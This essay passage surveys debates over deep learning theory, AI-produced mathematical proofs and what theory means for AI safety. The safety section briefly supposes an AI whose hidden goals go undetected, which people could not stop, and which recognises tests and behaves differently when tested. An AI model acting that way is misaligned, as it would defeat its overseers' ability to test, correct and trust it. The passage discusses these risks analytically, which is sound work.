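LawrenceC answered that physicists already knew a great deal about the sun by the 1930s. They knew that it was mostly hydrogen and helium, and that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus. In the 1920s, Arthur Eddington had argued that the mass lost when hydrogen turns into helium powered the sun. The sun has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms and gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. By E = mc², turning a tenth of that mass from hydrogen into helium would release enough energy for the sun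 to shine at that rate for about 10 billion years.

LawrenceC compares deep learning theory with the theory of stars. Scaling laws correspond to the known statistical relations between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars, and the infinite limits are perhaps a rough counterpart to the early theory of what stars become when they die. But deep learning theory has hardly any counterpart to knowing what the sun is made of or where its energy comes from, because nobody can explain in more than a rudimentary way how gradient descent produces capable systems.

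LawrenceC preferred a comparison with Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the sun was about 20 million years old. Evidence from biology pointed to at least hundreds of millions of years. Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity or relativity, and he couldn't have reached the right answer with the physics he had, however long he worked on it. LawrenceC thinks classical learning theory was stuck in a similar way, and that anyone proposing an ambitious new theory should identify the new insight that sets it apart or produce interesting experimental results.

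Vaintrob accepted the historical corrections and offered mean-field theory as a candidate. Vaintrob said the tangent kernel expands around a trivial theory, while mean-field theory uses non-trivial ones that behave better. According to unpublished work by Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni, mean-field theory explains how a network can learn any mechanism that fits in a small circuit from a reasonable number of examples. It also reproduces the right algorithm for modular addition, which the kernel theory doesn't. So far the result on small circuits covers only Bayesian learning, not gradient descent.

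Vaintrob and LawrenceC used different standards. Vaintrob asked whether researchers were accumulating the parts of a later theory, while LawrenceC asked how much the existing parts already explained about what people care about. Deep learning theory could do well by the first standard and poorly by the second. The first is more lenient, because nobody can check which parts belong to the final theory until it exists. LawrenceC wanted much more research on theory, though not of the classical kind, so the two did not disagree about funding.

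### Will AI systems supply the theory?

Another objection to human work on theory is that AI will understand itself before we do. When Simon and colleagues wrote their paper, they thought AI was unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory on its own. They expected the breakthroughs to come from people using AI or working with it.

That answer looks less safe now. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine describes the result as the first historically significant proof by an AI model. In October OpenAI released 372 more results. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), they include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the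 distribution of prime numbers. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

All of these problems had precise statements before the AIs started work on them. Frank (2026) points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that, for the results up to October, people gave the AIs both the problems and the history of human work on them. Many open problems in deep learning theory don't have precise statements. For example, Simon and colleagues ask whether training favours functions that are simple in some precise sense. Nobody can prove or refute this until someone chooses a measure of simplicity. Candidates include the size of the weights, the size of a circuit and the length of a program.

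Proving theorems has probably not been the main obstacle to progress. Theorists proved many correct bounds that explained little, while the random-label experiments and the discovery of the edge of stability changed the field without any difficult mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from pure mathematics of a theorem whose proof took only a few pages once the preliminaries were right.

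AI could start now on the exceptions, which are fairly precise questions where better proofs would help. Theorists would like to know how wide a network must be before its best learning rate stabilizes, and when gradient descent provably learns features.

AI could also help find the right assumptions, because experiments on networks take few resources and a computer can score many of them. An AI system could propose thousands of formulas for scaling exponents and test each one on trained models. Some formulas might fit by luck. If 1,000 wrong formulas each had a 1% chance of fitting the existing results, about 10 would fit. The formulas that fit would then have to predict exponents for data not used in the search.

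Even a correct theory might not help people understand anything. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, compared its proof to the writing of "someone who's on psychedelics". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the physicist Mario Krenn expects that physics will soon also have solutions that physicists can't follow.

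Krenn thinks AI tools may break such solutions into manageable pieces. There is some evidence that people can learn from a machine in this way. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters learn ideas from the program AlphaZero by solving puzzles, without verbal explanation. Newsroom America reports that the players got better at the puzzles and seemed to understand some of the ideas, though it was hard to tell how fully.

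Whether an unreadable theory would be good enough depends on its use. An engineer who wants the best learning rate needs only a reliable number. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI system has more reason to want a theory that people can check, particularly if another AI wrote the theory.

### What is at stake for safety

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the lack of theory makes advanced AI dangerous. Developers grow AI systems by gradient descent instead of designing them, so they can't choose a system's goals directly or read them off its weights. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. If a system became much more capable than people and had the wrong goals, people could not stop it. Developers can test their methods only on weaker systems, so the methods would have to work the first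 time they were used on such a capable one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemy and think that nobody should build such a system with anything like present knowledge.

The best reply is that people make many things safe enough without a deep theory. Surgeons, for example, learned from experience which doses of anaesthetic were dangerous. Developers can also test AI systems, limit what the systems can do, and monitor them with tools that are only partly understood. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that moved towards such tools are working on this kind of partial understanding.

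Even if a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can only be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures. This may be acceptable if the failures are small and developers can fix them, but not if one failure could be irreversible. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which would be false if the system could recognise a test and behave differently.

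Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for the danger depends on both the lack of theory and the premise that the first serious failure would be too large to recover from. Someone who rejects that premise can agree with them completely about the state of the theory and still favour testing.

It is also unclear how much learning mechanics would help. Simon and colleagues argue that governments can't easily regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that an understandable theory would give governments a starting point for overseeing AI. In the opinion piece *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, the Fields medallist Tsimerman (2026) argues more broadly that mathematics can help us understand the foundations of a technology. But LawrenceC points out that learning mechanics isn't meant to be a rigorous tool for auditing a particular model, and addressing the worry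 about hidden goals seems to require such a tool. Learning mechanics would most likely help indirectly, by giving interpretability better foundations.

Hoogland thought theory could help safety researchers build interpretability tools and choose better experiments, but also saw a risk that it would make AI more capable. In 2023 Hoogland therefore called it fortunate that learning theory had not yet shown signs of practical use, which was the main complaint of most other critics.

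### Facts, standards and forecasts

More evidence would settle only some of these disagreements.

| Question in dispute | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies rely on theory when they train large models? | Fact | Published training settings, with the reasons for them |
| Does mean-field theory explain generalisation? | Fact | A published proof, and tests on networks trained by gradient descent |
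| How much credit does a retrodiction deserve? | Standard | No experiment, though critics could say beforehand how many fitted constants they would allow |
| Must a theory of deep learning explain the algorithms inside a network? | Standard | No experiment; a narrower title would remove much of the dispute |
| Will theorists predict scaling exponents for ordinary web text? | Forecast | Predictions published before anyone trains the models |
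| Will AI find a theory that people can understand? | Forecast | Tests of whether people who learn the theory can predict new results without the AI |
| Could people recover from the first serious failure of a very capable AI? | Forecast | Evidence from smaller failures, which may not resemble a large one |

The forecasts are the easiest to leave vague. Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of learning mechanics can solve their ten open problems within the next decade, by about 2036. Jackel's 1995 bet likewise had a deadline, 2000. The forecast for scaling exponents will be fairly easy to check because the answer is a number. Another of the ten problems is to work out what a theory of natural data would look like. Unless someone says beforehand what would count as an answer, optimists and sceptics could both claim in 2036 to have been right.
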